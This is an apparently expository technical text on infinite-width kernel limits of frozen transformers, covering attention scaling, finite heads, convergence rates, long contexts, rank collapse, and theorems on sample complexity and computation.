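The kernel $K_{trans}$ describes a frozen transformer exactly only in the infinite-width limit. For this limit to hold, the attention scores need a particular scale, the number of heads has to grow with the width, and the string length and depth have to stay fixed. Transformers used in practice meet some of these conditions much better than others.

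### Two ways to scale the scores

The derivation divided each query-key product by $\sqrt{d_{head}}$, as standard transformers do. The product is typically about this size when the query and key matrices are independent, so the scaled score stays random and of order 1 at any width.

In 2019 Greg Yang proposed dividing by $d_{head}$ instead. The typical score then has size $1/\sqrt{d_{head}}$, which is 0.06 at a head dimension of 256 and vanishes as the width grows. Every attention weight therefore tends to $1/T$, and attention reduces to average pooling, as Hron and colleagues point out. The resulting kernel is the one for $\beta=0$, which compares word frequencies and ignores word order. This scaling makes proofs easier because the attention weights are no longer random in the limit, so even a single head has Gaussian outputs, and general theorems about wide networks apply.

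A simple repair is to start the queries and keys with the same matrix, $W_Q=W_K$. The product of a token's query with its own key is then a sum of squares and grows like $d_{head}$. After division by $d_{head}$, the score between two positions settles on the similarity of the tokens there, and the kernel becomes

$$\kappa_{ab}(x,x')=\sum_{i,j}\tilde\kappa_{ij}(x,x')\,\zeta\big(\tilde\kappa(x,x)\big)_{ai}\,\zeta\big(\tilde\kappa(x',x')\big)_{bj},$$

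where $\zeta$ is the softmax over each row. Each position now attends mostly to positions that resemble it, and above all to itself.

This helps very little in the one-layer network. No other token resembles #, so the last position puts a large weight on itself and the same smaller weight on every other token. For "A #" and "B #" at $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0$, the weight is 0.73 on # and 0.27 on the letter. The normalised attention kernel between the two strings is 0.88, compared with 0.44 for random scores. Because all ordinary tokens get equal weight, the kernel again depends only on how often each word occurs. "dog bites man #" and "man bites dog #" therefore have the same features, and strings that share only # have the same kernel value regardless of their pattern of repetition.

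Hron and colleagues also prove, more generally, that no choice of fixed attention weights gives the kernel of a convolutional layer, the standard building block of image networks. That kernel compares two patches of an image by matching their pixels, top left with top left, centre with centre, and so on. Patches of two pixels are enough to show why attention fails. The kernel must give weight 1/2 to each matching pair and 0 to each mismatched pair. Fixed attention weights $w_1,w_2$ at one position and $v_1,v_2$ at the other give the pair $(i,j)$ the weight $w_iv_j$. If $w_1v_1$ and $w_2v_2$ are both 1/2, none of the four numbers is zero, so the mismatched pairs get nonzero weight too.

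Random attention weights avoid this limitation. If half the heads attend only to the first pixel of every patch and the other half only to the second, the average product of the weights is 1/2 for matching pairs and 0 for the rest. The $\sqrt{d_{head}}$ scaling keeps the attention weights random, so it can in principle produce the convolutional kernel. Hron and colleagues prove only that some distribution of scores produces this kernel, so it remains open whether ordinary Gaussian weights come close.

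### A finite number of heads

The randomness that makes the $\sqrt{d_{head}}$ scaling more expressive also makes the limit harder to reach. Because the number of scores does not grow with the width, a single head stays random, and the attention kernel of an infinitely wide network with $H$ heads is

$$K_H(X,Y)=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^H a^h(X)^\top C_{XY}\,a^h(Y),$$

where $a^h$ holds the attention weights of head $h$ at the last position. The terms are independent draws of the same random quantity, whose mean is $K_{attn}$. If one term has standard deviation $\sigma_1$, the average has standard deviation $\sigma_1/\sqrt H$, and no increase in $d_{emb}$, $d_{head}$ or $d_{mlp}$ makes it smaller. Each term lies between 0 and $1+\gamma^2$, so $\sigma_1$ is at most half of $1+\gamma^2$.

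For "A #" and "B #" at $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0$, numerical integration gives $\sigma_1\approx0.24$, almost as large as the kernel value of 0.283. The typical error on this kernel value would be 0.08 for the original transformer, which had 8 heads of dimension 64, and 0.02 for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had 96 heads of dimension 128. GPT-3's embedding dimension of $96\times128=12{,}288$ contributes an error of only about 0.009 to an inner product of two random embeddings, so at these sizes the number of heads limits the accuracy more than the width does.

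Training the readout of a very wide network with few heads is still kernel regression, but with $K_H$ instead of $K_{attn}$. $K_H$ depends on the random weights, so two networks with different random weights converge to different predictors. $K_H$ also changes when we rename the tokens in both strings, because with few heads some tokens happen to count more than others. The earlier prediction of exactly 0 for "C #", after training on "A #" and "B #" with opposite labels, therefore requires infinitely many heads.

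Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi (2025), in *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer*, worked out the full distribution of the attention output for a fixed number of heads $H$. In their limit, the scores are Gaussian and independent of the value vectors, which are also Gaussian. Given the scores, the output is a fixed linear combination of Gaussian vectors, so it is Gaussian. Its variance $V$ depends on the scores and so changes from one random network to the next. The overall distribution is therefore a mixture of Gaussians with different variances, which has heavier tails than a single Gaussian. Its excess kurtosis, a measure of heavy tails that is 0 for a Gaussian, equals $3\,\mathrm{Var}(V)/\mathbb E[V]^2$. Since $V$ is a sum of independent contributions from the heads, the excess kurtosis falls in proportion to $1/H$.

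Their simulations used strings of four tokens and 50,000 random draws for each distribution. With two heads, the gap between the finite network and the predicted limit shrank steadily as the width rose from 16 to 1,024. At width 256, the prediction fitted both a single head and 256 heads. It also fitted when they kept the head dimension at 64 and added heads as the network grew, from one head at width 64 to 16 heads at width 1,024. This last case is closest to practice, because large models grow mostly by adding heads. The proofs of the kernel limit, however, let $d_{head}$ go to infinity as well. This difference seems minor, because a score that sums 64 products is already nearly Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis of $6/64\approx0.09$.

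The theorem covers one attention layer, and Sakai and colleagues describe extending it to several layers as challenging. The available Gaussian limits for deep stacks still rely on infinitely many heads. *Gaussian Process Limit Reveals Structural Benefits of Graph Transformers* (2026) assumes this for all four architectures it covers.

### How fast the error shrinks

Convergence theorems justify the limit but do not establish how wide a network must be for the limit to be a good approximation. *Quantitative Gaussian-Process Limits of Tensor Programs* (Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan, 2026) gives error bounds for a very broad class of architectures. Yang's Tensor Programs formalism describes a network as a list of elementary steps, each of which multiplies a vector by a random matrix or applies a function to each coordinate. The same matrix may appear in several steps, so the formalism covers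 recurrent networks and the evaluation of one network on several inputs.

Agazzi and colleagues prove that the distance between a finite network and its Gaussian limit is at most a constant times

$$\sum_{m}\frac{1}{\sqrt m},$$

where $m$ runs over the hidden widths. The distance here is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two random quantities remain when we pair their values as closely as possible. For a trained readout, a corollary matters more: the inner products of the features approach the limiting kernel at the same rate. Quadrupling every width halves the bound. The proof goes through the program step by step. At each matrix multiplication it drives the finite and the infinite network with the same Gaussian noise, so that only the differences in their kernels can add to the error. The functions in the network must be Lipschitz, meaning that their slope is bounded,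 and the ReLU satisfies this.

The bound needs further assumptions for attention. It applies to scores divided by $d_{head}$, because the proof requires every score to converge to a fixed number. If queries and keys are independent, that number is zero, so the theorem bounds how quickly attention approaches average pooling. Agazzi and colleagues note that the $\sqrt{d_{head}}$ scaling would need a quantitative central limit theorem instead.

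They also assume that the vectors produced by the random matrices do not become linearly dependent in the limit. Because the scores still fluctuate at finite width, a linear relation that is exact in the limit may hold only approximately in a real network, and their argument then fails. Stacks of attention layers can easily violate this assumption. Under average pooling, every position of a string gets the same vector, and the next random matrix maps these to identical outputs. A skip connection avoids the problem by keeping the positions distinct.

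For scores with the standard scaling, the variance bounds in Guan and Bradic's proof provide part of what is needed to derive a convergence rate. *A Mean-Field Theory of Transformers* (2026) studies a different setting, in which the tokens evolve in continuous time. It shows that over any fixed time interval, the difference between $H$ randomly drawn heads and infinitely many is at most of order $\sqrt{\log H}/\sqrt H$. Apart from the logarithm, this is the same rate as for a single layer.

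### Long strings

All the limits so far keep the number of tokens $T$ fixed while the network grows. In current models, $T$ is often at least as large as the embedding dimension, so we also need to know how the kernel behaves on long strings.

Suppose first that the width is infinite and then let $T$ grow at a fixed $\beta$, with no word making up a fixed share of the string. The denominator of the softmax is then a sum of many random terms and settles close to its mean, $Te^{\beta^2(1+\gamma^2)/2}$. Replacing it by that number turns the softmax expectation into an ordinary Gaussian one, and to leading order

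$$K_{attn}(X,Y)\approx\frac1{T^2}\sum_{i,j}(C_{XY})_{ij}\,e^{\beta^2(C_{XY})_{ij}}.$$

With $\gamma=0$ the entries of $C_{XY}$ are 0 or 1, so attention multiplies the word-frequency kernel by $e^{\beta^2}$, a constant that normalisation removes. With $\gamma>0$ the kernel still depends on word order, because a word that appears at the same position in both strings gets a larger exponential. The dependence on repetition patterns between strings with different symbols, which made attention useful for short strings, disappears at this order. It remains when $\gamma=0$ and long strings use only a few different symbols, because repeated words then share one score and the denominator stays random.

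Random attention can remain selective in long strings only if the scores grow with $T$. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, derived the required size by treating a row of the attention matrix as a random energy model, a model from statistical physics with the same mathematical form. Suppose the tokens have unit length and are nearly orthogonal, and the scores have standard deviation $b\sqrt{\log T}$. The largest of $T$ independent scores is then close to $b\sqrt2\log T$, and its exponential is comparable to the sum of the other exponentials only when $b$ reaches $\sqrt2$. Below this threshold, any one token's share of attention tends to zero, while above it a few randomly chosen tokens take a fixed share even in an infinitely long string.

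For 1,024 tokens, the threshold is a score standard deviation of 3.7. At a standard deviation of 1, far below the threshold, a head spreads its attention over the equivalent of about $1024/e\approx377$ tokens. The transition is gradual at realistic lengths, and Giorlandino and Goldt expect their formulas to be least accurate from about half the threshold upwards.

Another approach lets the number of tokens and the widths grow together at fixed ratios. Each entry of a matrix of inner products still has an error of order one over the square root of the width. But the number of rows now grows in proportion to the width, and the small errors together change the matrix's eigenvalues by an amount that does not vanish. Since the eigenvalues determine how a readout learns, the fixed-length kernel gives the wrong learning curve in this regime.

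Hayase, Collins and Karakida (2026), in *Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention*, found a substitute. *Gaussian equivalence* means that a complicated random matrix has the same limiting distribution of singular values as a simpler Gaussian one. (The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly it stretches vectors along its various directions.) For $n$ orthogonal tokens and fixed $\beta$, the attention matrix has one singular value close to 1, which belongs to uniform averaging. Almost all the others are of order $1/\sqrt n$. After subtracting the uniform average and multiplying by $\sqrt n$, we can replace the attention matrix by

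$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big(\beta\,S+\sqrt{e^{\beta^2}-1-\beta^2}\;W\Big),$$

where $S$ is the matrix of scores at $\beta=1$ and $W$ is pure noise with independent normal entries. The linear part of the exponential keeps the scores, and everything nonlinear acts like noise. At $\beta=1$ the scores account for 58 percent of the variance, while at $\beta=2$ they account for only 7 percent. An earlier model had treated all the entries before normalisation as independent, and Hayase and colleagues show that it predicts the wrong distribution because it leaves out the correlations between scores.

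In *Gaussian Equivalence for Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Hayase and Karakida (2026) extended the result to a whole layer with a fixed number of heads, including the value and output matrices. They compared it with softmax attention at the dimensions of seven published models, using random weights and orthogonal inputs. On average the eigenvalues differed by 0.24 to 2.82 percent of their mean, and by 0.62 percent for the dimensions of GPT-3.

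They then used the equivalence to predict how a linear readout learns from frozen attention features. The training examples here are the tokens of one long string, each with its own target. For gradient descent in very small steps from a readout at zero, the expected training loss at time $t$, relative to its starting value, is

$$\int e^{-2tx}\,d\nu(x),$$

where $\nu$ is the limiting distribution of the eigenvalues of the features' Gram matrix. Eigenvalues at zero produce a plateau that the loss never leaves, and small positive ones produce a slow decline. Adding heads of a fixed width turned the plateau first into a slow decline and then into a fast one, and simulated softmax networks followed the predicted curves. But if the output dimension is too small, no number of heads removes the plateau.

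A second set of predictions is about how accurately ridge regression recovers known readout coefficients from noisy targets. With an output dimension of $n/2$, the error peaks when the total width of the value vectors equals the output dimension. With a fixed number of weights, the error has two peaks, one where the total value width equals $n$ and one where the output dimension equals $n$. Near these points the Gram matrix has very small eigenvalues, which amplify the noise. Adding heads to a frozen transformer can therefore increase the error before reducing it.

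Many language models share keys and values between heads to save memory. When the projections are independent and Gaussian, this sharing doesn't change the limiting spectrum at fixed head count and widths. Using the same matrix for the keys and values within each head does change the spectrum. At the same widths and number of weights, using one matrix within each head gave a larger error than sharing keys and values between pairs of heads when there were 2 or 4 heads, and a smaller error when there were 8, 16 or 32.

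These predictions are precise, but they apply to unusual inputs. The tokens are orthogonal, so no word can repeat, whereas the symbolic tasks in the theorem of Boix-Adserà and colleagues depend on patterns of repeated symbols. The errors also concern the tokens and coefficients of one string, so they do not measure how well a readout generalises to new strings.

### Depth and rank collapse

The layer rule of Hron and colleagues holds for any fixed depth as the width goes to infinity, but it does not guarantee that a deep kernel is useful. In a deep stack of random attention layers, the vectors of all the tokens in a string become alike, which is called *rank collapse* because the matrix of token vectors approaches rank one. Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, recount an earlier proof by Dong and co-workers that without skip connections the collapse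 is doubly exponential in the number of layers. Once two tokens have the same vector, later attention cannot separate them by content, and if all tokens have the same vector, every weighted average of them is also that vector.

Every entry of the kernel's similarity table for two inputs becomes the same number, so the table shows how similar the inputs are overall but not which token is at which position. No readout can recover word order from these features or assign different labels to different tokens. Two inputs can still be told apart if their collapsed vectors differ, but the MLP blocks gradually remove that difference too, as in the deep fully connected networks whose normalised kernel approaches 1.

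Making the attention sharper delays the collapse very little. In the long-string theory of Giorlandino and Goldt, the threshold for selective attention is $b=\sqrt{2/(1-\rho)}$ for normalised tokens with average similarity $\rho$, so it rises as the tokens become more alike. For example, if tokens have a similarity of 0.2, $b=2$ exceeds the threshold of 1.58, so attention is selective, and one layer raises the similarity to 0.54. The threshold is then 2.09, so the next layer averages over all tokens and the similarity becomes 1.

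A skip connection slows the process down. With uniform attention and a plain skip connection, each layer adds the mean $\bar\kappa$ of the similarity table to every entry. The mean therefore doubles with each layer, while the differences between entries stay the same. After $L$ layers,

$$\kappa_{ab}(x,x')=\tilde\kappa_{ab}(x,x')+(2^L-1)\,\bar\kappa(x,x').$$

For 100 orthogonal tokens, the normalised similarity between two of them is 0.01 after one layer, 0.39 after six and 0.98 after twelve. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) similarly reports that token correlations are close to 1 after 12 layers at initialisation.

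Noci and colleagues analyse a remedy that multiplies the output of each attention and MLP branch by a factor of order $1/\sqrt L$ before adding it to the skip connection. The factor $2^L$ in the formula becomes $(1+1/L)^L$, which never exceeds $e$, and the similarity in the example then stays below 0.02 at any depth. They prove this for uniform attention and linear MLPs without layer normalisation. In simulations with the scaling, layer normalisation made little difference. Without the scaling, normalising before each block instead of after it seemed to slow the collapse.

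Giorlandino and Goldt include the softmax, the ReLU and layer normalisation, and compute how strong the skip connection must be for a given depth. Their predictions matched the token similarities in a randomly initialised BERT, a language model that reads text in both directions. In 60-layer versions, networks that started in the collapsed regime failed to train. So did those whose scores started above the threshold, because their attention was stuck on a few random tokens. In models that generate text from left to right, early tokens attend to only a few others and remain distinct, and collapse appears among the later ones.

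Another option is to change the attention itself. Giorlandino and Goldt subtract the average of the value vectors from the attention output, which removes the term that grows with depth. In their calculations, this prevents collapse whether the normalisation comes before or after each block. *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (2023) describes a more radical change, in which every token initially attends only to itself. (This differs from the identity attention of Hron and colleagues, which uses the raw scores as weights.) The 2023 scheme preserves the token similarities perfectly and works as a starting point for training, since the network can learn to mix tokens later. It can be a bad initialisation when only the readout is trained, however, because the tokens then never mix and the network is just an MLP applied to each position separately.

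The order of the limits also matters for depth. The kernel is deterministic because the width goes to infinity while the number of layers stays fixed. Giorlandino and Goldt cite later work by Noci and co-workers in which width and depth grow in proportion, in a modified transformer without layer normalisation. In that limit, the small random errors from each layer accumulate, and the table of token similarities follows a stochastic differential equation. The table remains random even in an infinitely large network, so a single fixed kernel no longer describes the frozen features.

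## Theorems on sample size, symmetry and computation

The symbolic tasks that Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved a wide frozen transformer can solve are *template tasks*. The label depends on the pattern of repeated symbols (the template, such as $\alpha\beta\alpha$) and not on which symbols fill it. Other theorems concern how many examples the kernel requires for other kinds of task and how much computation a prediction takes. An upper bound on the sample size is a number of examples guaranteed to be enough, although fewer may work. A lower bound is a number below which the model fails. Upper bounds for two models therefore do not show which model needs more data.

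### Averages over tokens

Fu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *What Can a Single Attention Layer Learn?*, studied one attention layer with $M$ heads whose queries and keys stay frozen at random values. The input consists of a query token $x_0$ and $N$ key tokens $x_1,\dots,x_N$, all vectors of length 1 in $d$ dimensions. Write $\tilde x$ for a token with an extra coordinate 1 at the end. The output is

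$$f(x_0,\dots,x_N)=\sum_{m=1}^M\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sigma\big(\tilde x_0^\top W_m\tilde x_i\big)\;v_m\cdot\tilde x_i .$$

The matrix $W_m$ stands for the product of a head's query and key matrices. Its entries are Gaussian with variance 1/4, which gives every score a variance of 1. The function $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which replaces the softmax. The model has no positional encodings or MLP. Training changes only the value vectors $v_m$.

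The trained value vectors sit inside the attention layer, so this is not strictly a network with only its readout trained. The fit is still linear, because each $v_m$ multiplies the fixed features $\frac1N\sum_i\sigma(\tilde x_0^\top W_m\tilde x_i)\,\tilde x_i$ of head $m$. Freezing the values would put a random projection between these features and the readout, but this would not change the kernel in the limit of infinitely many heads and infinite width. That kernel follows from the layer rule of Hron and colleagues with the ReLU as $\zeta$, up to a constant factor.

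The theorems cover targets of the form

$$f_\star(x_0,\dots,x_N)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N F(x_0,x_i),$$

where $F$ has a convergent power series. Reordering the keys does not change such a function. But the class leaves out many other functions that ignore order, namely those that depend on two keys at once. Suppose that, for a fixed query, the keys "A A" and "B B" should give $+1$ and "A B" should give $-1$. The ReLU treats every key separately, so the model's output is itself an average of some function $g$ over the keys. Then $g$ must be $+1$ at both A and B, and the output on "A B" is $+1$ as well. Results about this model therefore do not extend to template tasks, where a softmax (whose denominator couples the keys) or an MLP has to detect such repetitions.

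To measure how complicated a target is, Fu and colleagues expand $F$ into terms of degree $r$ in $x_0$ and $s$ in $x_i$, with coefficients $f_{rs}$, and define

$$B(f_\star)=\sum_k C_k\sum_{\max(r,s)=k}\|f_{rs}\|^2,\qquad C_k=k^{4.5}\,4^k\ \ (C_0=1).$$

High-degree terms count exponentially more. For a loss whose slope is at most 1 and value vectors of limited size, the error after training on $n$ examples exceeds that of the best function in the class by at most about

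$$\sqrt{B(f_\star)}\left(\frac1{\sqrt n}+\frac{d}{\sqrt{\delta M}}\right)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, up to logarithmic factors. The number of tokens $N$ does not appear. Quadrupling the data halves the first term, and the second keeps up if the number of heads grows like $d^2n$. For $d=16$ and 1,000 examples, $d^2n$ is 256,000, far more heads than any real transformer has.

Fu and colleagues compare this with a random-features network without attention, which reads all the tokens as one long vector. For the target $(\beta\cdot x_0)^p$ with $\|\beta\|=1$, the bound is of order $\sqrt{4^p/n}$ with attention and $\sqrt{(N+2)^p/n}$ without it. The sample size guaranteed to be enough is therefore smaller with attention by a factor of about $(N/4)^p$, which is 256 for $N=16$ keys and $p=4$. The ratio is the same for the average of $(x_0\cdot x_i)^p$, where both sample sizes also grow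 like $d^p$. For some targets the bound without attention is infinite, so it guarantees nothing, but this does not prove that learning fails.

The comparison is between two upper bounds. Fu and colleagues note that matching lower bounds exist for the attention-free network, but only for uniformly distributed tokens, so they do not rely on them. The attention-free network also has to learn from data that the order of the keys is irrelevant, while the attention layer has this symmetry built in. Averaging ordinary random features of each pair $(x_0,x_i)$ over $i$ would build in the same symmetry without attention, so the factor $(N/4)^p$ reflects the symmetry more than the attention scores.

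In simulations with $d=N=16$, both networks had 17,000 trained weights and were trained on 16 to 4,096 examples. On averages of $(\beta\cdot x_i)^2$ and $(\beta\cdot x_i)^4$, the attention-free network learned almost nothing, while the attention layer did much better with only 1,000 heads.

The distribution of the frozen weights matters too. In four layers of BERT, Fu and colleagues found that the learned query-key products look more like the identity matrix than like random matrices with mean zero, so they added the identity to $W_m$ on the token coordinates. The score becomes $x_0\cdot x_i$ plus noise, so heads tend to favour tokens similar to the query. Initializing the query and key weights with the same matrix has a similar effect, but at infinite width it removes the randomness that adding the identity keeps.

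Suppose the target is the average of $(x_0\cdot x_i)^p(\beta\cdot x_i)$, which depends on how similar each key is to the query. For an error of 0.01, the bounds require about $(4d)^p$ examples with mean-zero weights and $(8p+48)^{p+3}$ with the added identity. The second number does not depend on the dimension $d$, but it is so large that at $p=3$ it is the smaller of the two only when $d$ exceeds 1,296.

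In the simulation with $p=3$ and $d=16$, the network with the added identity (four times as large as in the theorem) did better, even though its bound was 139 billion examples and the other network's was 262,144. The bounds are therefore too loose at this size to rank the two. On the two targets that do not involve the query, however, the mean-zero weights did better. Training only the final layer cannot correct a poor choice of weight distribution, and the best choice depends on the task.

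### Eigenvalues and the order of learning

Lavie, Gur-Ari and Ringel (2024), in *Towards Understanding Inductive Bias in Transformers*, studied sample size through the eigenvalues of the kernel. Their network has one attention layer with positional encodings and an MLP. They train all the weights by noisy gradient descent with weight decay, but at infinite width the average result is the same as kernel ridge regression with the NNGP kernel, so the analysis also applies when only the readout is trained.

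For inputs drawn from a distribution $p$, an eigenfunction $\varphi$ of the kernel satisfies

$$\mathbb E_{Y\sim p}\big[K(X,Y)\,\varphi(Y)\big]=\mu\,\varphi(X),$$

where the number $\mu$ is its eigenvalue. Any target that the kernel can express is a sum $\sum_i g_i\varphi_i$ of eigenfunctions with positive eigenvalues. For large $n$ and a ridge $\lambda$, the prediction averaged over training sets is approximately

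$$\sum_i\frac{\mu_i}{\mu_i+\lambda/n}\;g_i\,\varphi_i(X).$$

The kernel fit multiplies each component of the target by its own factor, which is near 0 when $n$ is much smaller than $\lambda/\mu_i$, 1/2 when $n=\lambda/\mu_i$, and near 1 when $n$ is much larger. With $\lambda=1$ and 100 examples, the fit recovers 91 percent of a component with eigenvalue 0.1 and 9 percent of one with eigenvalue 0.001. The same formula gives the fitted values of $\pm0.77$ in the earlier example with two training points, if the Gram matrix's eigenvalue of 0.341 replaces $n\mu_i$.

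Finding the eigenvalues of a transformer's kernel is hard in general, but symmetry restricts them. If we reorder the tokens of two strings in the same way, keeping the last token in place because it supplies the query, the kernel between them stays the same. This is because the network uses the same weights at every position and the positional vectors are drawn independently. The kernel can still depend on word order, since reordering only one of the strings can change its value. A positional table in which neighbouring positions have similar vectors would break the symmetry.

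Suppose the data distribution has the symmetry too, so every reordering of a string is equally likely. If reordering turns one eigenfunction into another, the two have the same eigenvalue. All eigenvalues are nonnegative and add up to the average of $K(X,X)$, which we can scale to 1. So if reorderings mix $D$ independent eigenfunctions with one another, their shared eigenvalue is at most $1/D$.

For a vocabulary of two words, let $x_i$ be $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the word at position $i$. The groups for a context of $T=100$ tokens are as follows.

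| Degree of asymmetry $k$ | Example of a function | Size of the group | Largest possible eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $x_1+x_2+\dots+x_{100}$ | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | $x_1-x_2$ | 99 | 0.010 |
| 2 | $(x_1-x_2)(x_3-x_4)$ | 4,850 | 0.00021 |
| 3 | $(x_1-x_2)(x_3-x_4)(x_5-x_6)$ | 156,750 | 0.0000064 |

At $\lambda=1$, the kernel needs at least as many examples as the group has members to recover half of such a function. In general the size of group $k$ grows like $T^k$, and so does the required number of examples. This lower bound holds within the large-$n$ approximation. The kernel first learns functions that ignore order, then those that single out individual positions, then those that depend on particular combinations of positions. This result is consistent with the guarantee of Fu and colleagues, whose targets all ignore the order of the keys and whose bound does not grow with the number of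 tokens.

To test the theory, Lavie and colleagues solved one example completely. In their data, each string alternates between two hidden states, and each state emits the first of two symbols with its own probability. These two probabilities vary from string to string, so the network must infer them from the context to predict the next token. Only tokens from the same state are interchangeable, so the symmetry covers reorderings within the odd positions and within the even positions.

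With linear attention and a linear MLP, only six of the functions the network can express are unaffected by these reorderings, and the target is built only from those six. Four of the six eigenvalues stay constant as $T$ grows, and the other two fall like $1/T$. The theory therefore predicts that the network needs a number of examples proportional to $T$ to make full use of a context of $T$ tokens.

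The predicted errors agreed well with exact kernel regression as $n$ and $T$ varied, even when the training strings had emission probabilities in two narrow ranges (0.40 to 0.43 and 0.50 to 0.53) and the test strings covered the whole range from 0 to 1. Both the predictions and the kernel regression describe infinite width, so comparing them tests the approximation and the eigenvalues but not how well they describe real networks. To test that, Lavie and colleagues trained a finite network with a nonlinear MLP on 8,000 strings, using ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Its outputs stayed close to those of the kernel, including on strings outside the training range. The attention was still linear, however, and they leave open whether the results hold for a large transformer.

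For softmax attention with a linear MLP, the numerically computed eigenvalues of functions that ignore order stay constant as $T$ grows, and those of the next group fall like $1/T$. These are the slowest declines that the group sizes allow. The number of examples needed for the same target then does not depend on $T$. A fully connected network gives all $T$ individual positions the same eigenvalue, so it needs on the order of $T$ examples even for targets that ignore order.

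Lavie and colleagues found that WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, comes close to a weaker form of the assumed symmetry, even though natural language depends on word order. If order did not matter, the correlations between words at two different positions would be the same for every pair of positions. A Fourier transform along the sequence would then give the same correlation matrix at every nonzero frequency and a different one at frequency zero. In the data, the matrices at the sampled nonzero frequencies resembled one another and had almost identical eigenvalues, while the matrix at zero was distinct.

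This result covers only correlations between two positions, so it supports the scaling law for functions that are linear in the context tokens, such as copying a word that occurred earlier. An induction head, which looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it, depends on pairs of context tokens. Lavie and colleagues did not measure the correlations that matter for functions of pairs.

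They also give a bound that needs no symmetry in the training data. Let $\varphi$ be an eigenfunction under a symmetric distribution, and train the kernel on any dataset with labels given by $\varphi$. The share of $\varphi$ that the kernel recovers, measured on the symmetric distribution, is at most $n\mu/\lambda$ times the average of $\varphi^2$ over the training inputs. Asymmetric data can therefore speed up learning only by making the average of $\varphi^2$ larger on the training inputs than under the symmetric distribution.

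### The cost of computing a prediction

A function that needs many examples can still be easy to compute. The product of $k$ particular tokens in the $\pm1$ example takes only $k-1$ multiplications, but nearly all of this function belongs to the group whose size grows like $T^k$. Davidovich and Ringel studied computation separately, by asking which tasks an infinitely wide transformer can keep solving as inputs get longer.

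They say that a transformer *captures* a task if learning it on short inputs carries over to long ones with very little extra data. For every small error rate $\delta$, there must be a number of examples $P_0$ and a length $T_0$ such that, after training on $P_0$ examples of length up to $T_0$, the network needs at most $C_0\log(T/T_0)$ further examples to answer correctly on all but a fraction $\delta$ of random inputs of any longer length $T$. Each doubling of the length therefore allows $0.69\,C_0$ more examples.

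Davidovich and Ringel argue that requiring no new examples would be too strict, because attention spreads out over longer inputs and even a correct procedure may need some readjustment. But if the number of new examples allowed grew like a power of $T$, the network could relearn the task at every length.

The *heuristic complexity* of a task measures how much computation the task itself requires. It is $O(T^k)$ if, for every $\delta$, some algorithm solves all but a fraction $\delta$ of random instances in $O(T^k)$ steps, where the constant may grow arbitrarily fast as $\delta$ shrinks. This is a weaker requirement than worst-case complexity. For example, a task has heuristic complexity $O(T^2)$ if an algorithm solves it in $T^2$ steps on average, since we can stop the algorithm after $T^2/\delta$ steps and guess on the few instances still unfinished.

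Capture and complexity are connected because the kernel predictor is an algorithm. With $P$ training examples and $N_{MC}$ random draws of the attention scores for each kernel value, it takes on the order of $P\,N_{MC}\,T^3$ operations. Each draw fills a $T\times T$ table of scores for each input and takes $O(T^3)$ operations. The covariance of the scores is the product of a query factor and a key factor, so sampling them only requires factorising $T\times T$ matrices, which takes $O(T^3)$ operations, rather than a full $T^2\times T^2$ covariance matrix, which would take $O(T^6)$. Multiplying the attention weights by the similarity table also takes $O(T^3)$ operations.

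If the transformer has captured the task, $P$ grows only like $\log T$. The sampling error is of order $\sqrt{P/N_{MC}}$, so $N_{MC}$ must grow in proportion to $P$ to keep it constant, and the whole prediction takes about $T^3(\log T)^2$ steps. Errors from one layer do not grow with $T$ as they pass through the next, because attention weights are positive and add up to 1. They can grow exponentially with the number of layers, so the argument needs a fixed depth. Every captured task therefore has heuristic complexity $O(T^{3+\epsilon})$ for any $\epsilon>0$. An infinitely wide transformer, with either the NNGP kernel or the NTK, cannot capture a task that has no heuristic this fast.

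For the one-layer network with a single query at the last position, the same reasoning gives a much lower limit. Its scores are sums of one random number per word and one per position, so drawing them takes $O(T)$ steps. One can also compute the similarity of the two averages in $O(T)$ steps by adding up the attention on each word and comparing the totals. This kernel can therefore capture only tasks with heuristics that run in nearly linear time.

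Davidovich and Ringel lower their general limit from $T^{3+\epsilon}$ to $T^{2+\epsilon}$ by using a finite network as the algorithm. One forward pass takes $O(T^2)$ steps at fixed width. They assume that the predictions of a network of width $N$ differ from those of the infinite-width predictor by order $P^\gamma/N$ for some constant $\gamma$. Since $P$ grows like $\log T$, the width only has to grow like a power of $\log T$. For the NNGP kernel, they derive this scaling with $\gamma=5$ by extending an earlier result on fully connected and convolutional networks. For the NTK and for networks that learn features, the scaling remains an assumption, and they note that nobody has fully explored it for inputs much longer than those used in training.

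Every finite transformer of fixed size already satisfies the $T^2$ limit. An infinitely wide transformer can express essentially any function, so in its case the limit comes from what it learns and not from what it can represent. The limit does not cover networks that write out intermediate steps before they answer.

Davidovich and Ringel also tested capture on finite transformers. They trained all the weights, so the results are not evidence about frozen features. They trained each network on short inputs until it reached a chosen accuracy, then switched to longer inputs and counted the additional examples it needed to regain that accuracy. For a captured task, this count should grow logarithmically with input length.

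It grew logarithmically for induction, where the network has to find the earlier occurrence of the last token and give the token after it. A network with two layers went from 50 tokens to as many as 10,000. Growth was also logarithmic for sorting a list of integers. For string matching, where the network has to decide whether a three-letter pattern occurs in a random string, growth was logarithmic only on average, since individual runs often changed slope. All three tasks have simple, fast algorithms.

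Three other tasks showed no capture. One was recognising the strings of a context-free grammar, a set of rules that builds strings by repeatedly splitting symbols in two. A 12-layer network needed more and more examples as the strings got longer. Davidovich and Ringel interpret this as a failure that the $T^2$ limit predicts. The prediction assumes that no heuristic recognises these strings in about $T^2$ steps, which they do not prove.

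The limit does not explain the other two failures. On random graphs with $T$ nodes, the networks had to compute either the length of the shortest path between two nodes or their minimum cut, which is the smallest number of connections whose removal separates them. For both tasks, the number of extra examples rose faster than logarithmically, even with 40 layers. But both fall within the limit, because standard algorithms solve shortest path on these graphs in about $T\log T$ steps and minimum cut in about $T^2\log T$.

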